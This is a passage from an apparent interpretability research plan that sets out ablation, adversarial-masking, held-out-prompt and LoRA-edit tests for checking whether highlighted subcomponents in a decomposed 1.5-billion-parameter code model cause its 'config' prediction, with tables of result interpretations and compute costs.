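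We therefore also keep only the top k highlighted subcomponents, for k = 0, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200, and replace the eight layers' other subcomponents and Δ with their averages. We leave the remaining 20 layers intact. If F is still as high as in the fine-tuned model at k = 0, those 20 layers can produce "config" with no prompt-specific output from the eight layers in the graph. If F is low even at k = 200, the highlighted subcomponents are not sufficient.

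A kept group may also contain subcomponents it doesn't need. Shi and colleagues test for unnecessary edges in a circuit by adding a random path and measuring the effect of removing one of the new edges. If removing an original edge has no more effect than that, the edge is probably unnecessary. They could remove about 20 per cent of the edges from the circuit for picking the right name, and about 50 per cent from a circuit for comparing years, with little loss of faithfulness. Here we can add random subcomponents to the kept group and compare the effect of removing them with the effect of removing highlighted ones.

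Finally, we hold the kept subcomponents at 1 and let an adversary minimize F by choosing masks between 0 and 1 for Δ and all the other subcomponents. In the four-layer model, this kind of search exposed circuits that worked only while everything else was absent. Longer searches do more damage, so we report the damage after 4, 20 and 80 steps. We run the same search with every open gate held at 1. If the adversary eliminates "config" even then, the decomposition is at fault, and we can infer little from the result about which subcomponents the graph should have highlighted.

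A failed search does not prove that no damaging masks exist. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It uses formal verification to certify that a circuit remains faithful for every activation the rest of the network could produce over a continuous range of inputs. Such a proof would be stronger evidence than any search, but it is probably impractical for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

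### Other tokens and other prompts

The highlighted subcomponents may support Rust code in general, or even all text. To test this, we remove them wherever they occur in 100 unrelated texts and record the change in the log-probability of the correct tokens. The texts should include Rust, Python and ordinary English that the model predicts well, so that there are good predictions to damage. We compare this change with the change from removing a matched control group. If removing the highlighted group lowers the log-probability of "config" no more than it lowers that of the correct tokens in the unrelated texts, the group is not specific to "config".

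We then repeat the experiment on 20 held-out prompts. Some should be other ways of writing the same kind of line, some should include a few lines of code before that line, and some should be lines where the developer's next token is not "config". The fine-tuning data covered 20 of the developer's repositories, so these lines should come from files written later.

We have reason to expect differences. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that circuits change when researchers resample the prompts or rephrase an input, and that a circuit can be faithful on some prompts but not others. The paper concludes that it may be impossible to find a circuit that covers every phrasing of a task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the choice of replacement values can also change the circuit, even for the same model and task, so we should keep those values fixed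 across prompts.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measures the stability of circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number of distinct parts across both. If two prompts each highlight 200 circles and share 120, the index is 120/280 = 0.43. Two random selections of 200 from 2,000 would share about 20, for an index of 0.05. A value near 0.05 would mean that the graph describes only one prompt.

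The held-out prompts allow another test from Shi and colleagues. If a kept group works like the full model, the group and the model should each have the higher F on about half of the prompts. If the kept group has the higher F on all 20, it has probably lost something that opposes "config". This test is demanding, and none of the four circuits from trained transformers that Shi and colleagues examined passed it.

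All of these tests used a single LoRA. Training a second LoRA on the same files would show whether the result for "config" comes from the developer's code or from one training run. The effect of an ablation can vary between training runs. Dhawan silenced the same eight cell types in 50 trained versions of the fly model, and this badly damaged motion detection in 40 of them, but two still passed the test.

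### Did the LoRA act through these subcomponents?

Even perfect ablation results would not test Kai's claim about fine-tuning. Removing a highlighted subcomponent also removes whatever the base model already had there, so "config" might disappear because the model can no longer process Rust. Testing the claim requires removing only what the LoRA added.

It would be convenient to look up each highlighted subcomponent in the base model's decomposition and compare the two, but their numbers do not correspond. Swapping the numbers of two subcomponents leaves the sum of all of them unchanged, so training assigns numbers arbitrarily. Kai reports finding the same labels on different component numbers in the two models. Nor would renumbering solve the problem, because one matrix can split in different ways. The 2 × 2 identity matrix, for example, is the sum of

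(1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ + (0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ,

but also of

½(1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ + ½(1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ,

and no piece of the first sum matches a piece of the second. When Kai calls the difference between the two sets of active subcomponents "the fingerprint", some of that difference may come from training the decomposition twice.

We can avoid matching altogether, because the LoRA's correction BA is known exactly and acts on the same activations as the fine-tuned model's subcomponents. We first remove BA from all eight layers in the graph. If "config" stays on top, the LoRA's changes in the other 20 layers are enough for the prediction. If "error" returns, we try two smaller edits in each matrix:

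- The narrow edit finds the weighted sum of highlighted subcomponents, c₁U₁V₁ᵀ + c₂U₂V₂ᵀ + …, that comes closest to BA, and subtracts it. This removes any strengthening of those subcomponents.
- The wide edit removes everything BA does to the part of the input that lies along the highlighted V vectors, including any new outputs.

For example, suppose the base model has a subcomponent with U = (1, 0), and the LoRA doesn't change V. If the LoRA doubles U to (2, 0), both edits restore (1, 0). If it adds a new output, changing U to (1, 1), the wide edit restores (1, 0), but the narrow edit gives (0.5, 0.5). If "Error" returns after the narrow edit, that would support Kai's account, in which fine-tuning promoted what was already there. If it returns only after the wide edit, the LoRA probably attached new outputs to existing inputs, which fits less well with the claim that the model learned nothing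 new.

We measure how much of the change each edit undoes:

share undone = (F(fine-tuned) − F(edited)) / (F(fine-tuned) − F(base)).

If F is 2 in the fine-tuned model, −0.5 in the base model and 0.5 after an edit, the share is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. We can also run the test in reverse by adding to the base model the part of BA that the wide edit removes, and checking whether "config" appears.

The controls should use the V vectors of unhighlighted subcomponents that are about equally active on the prompt, with the removed part scaled to the same size. Random directions would be too weak a control, because five random input directions in a space of 1,500 dimensions capture on average only 1/300 of the sum of BA's squared entries.

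### Reading the results

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The joined system does not predict "config" at about 0.26 | The scores describe a different network, so the decomposition needs retraining |
| Single effects exceed the controls and match the scores in rank and sign | The highlighted subcomponents help cause this prediction |
| Rank and sign match but sizes do not | The graph can select candidates but cannot measure their effects |
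| No single effect, but a joint effect far above the sum | The subcomponents probably back each other up |
| Small single effects that add up to the joint effect | Many subcomponents contribute independently |
| Large single effects whose sum exceeds the joint effect | The subcomponents probably form a chain |
| Effects no larger than those of the controls | The graph adds little to layer, matrix and activation strength |
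| Some low-scoring subcomponents have large effects | The graph misses hidden roles or wrongly closed gates |
| Keeping the top k works, but the adversarial search eliminates "config" | The group is sufficient by itself but is not a full account |
| Removing the subcomponents eliminates "config", but neither edit to the LoRA brings back "error" | The prediction needs them, but the LoRA made its decisive change elsewhere |

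Several rows can apply at once. The most likely outcome may be a few strong subcomponents near the output and many weak ones in earlier layers.

### Number of forward passes

Ablating 200 highlighted subcomponents and five controls for each takes 200 × (1 + 5) = 1,200 runs. The table also includes the other tests, with one replacement value and one run per ablation.

| Test | Forward passes |
|---|---|
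| Joined system: three settings and 20 random masks | 23 |
| Highlighted subcomponents | 200 |
| Matched controls | 1,000 |
| Low-scoring and closed subcomponents | 200 |
| Eight joint ablations, each with 100 random groups | 808 |
| Keeping the top k: seven sizes with 100 random groups each, plus k = 0 | 708 |
| 100 unrelated texts: intact, highlighted group removed, control group removed | 300 |
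| LoRA: base model, four edits and 100 controls | 105 |
| Total | 3,344 |

Integrated gradients with 100 points and eight adversarial searches of 80 steps add 740 forward and backward passes, equivalent in compute to about 2,220 forward passes. This brings the total to about 5,560, which takes less than five minutes at an assumed 50 milliseconds per forward pass. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the compute needed for patching grows with the number of prompts multiplied by the number of components. Repeating everything on 20 held-out prompts of similar length would bring the total time to just over an hour and a half.

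At this speed, we would not need to sample the low-scoring subcomponents on the original prompt. If each of the eight layers has 9,728 subcomponents, as many as a layer in Bushnaq and colleagues' model, and the prompt has four tokens, ablating every subcomponent at every token would take about 311,000 runs, or 4.3 hours. The same test on a 200-token prompt would take nine days, so we would still need to sample subcomponents on the longer held-out prompts.
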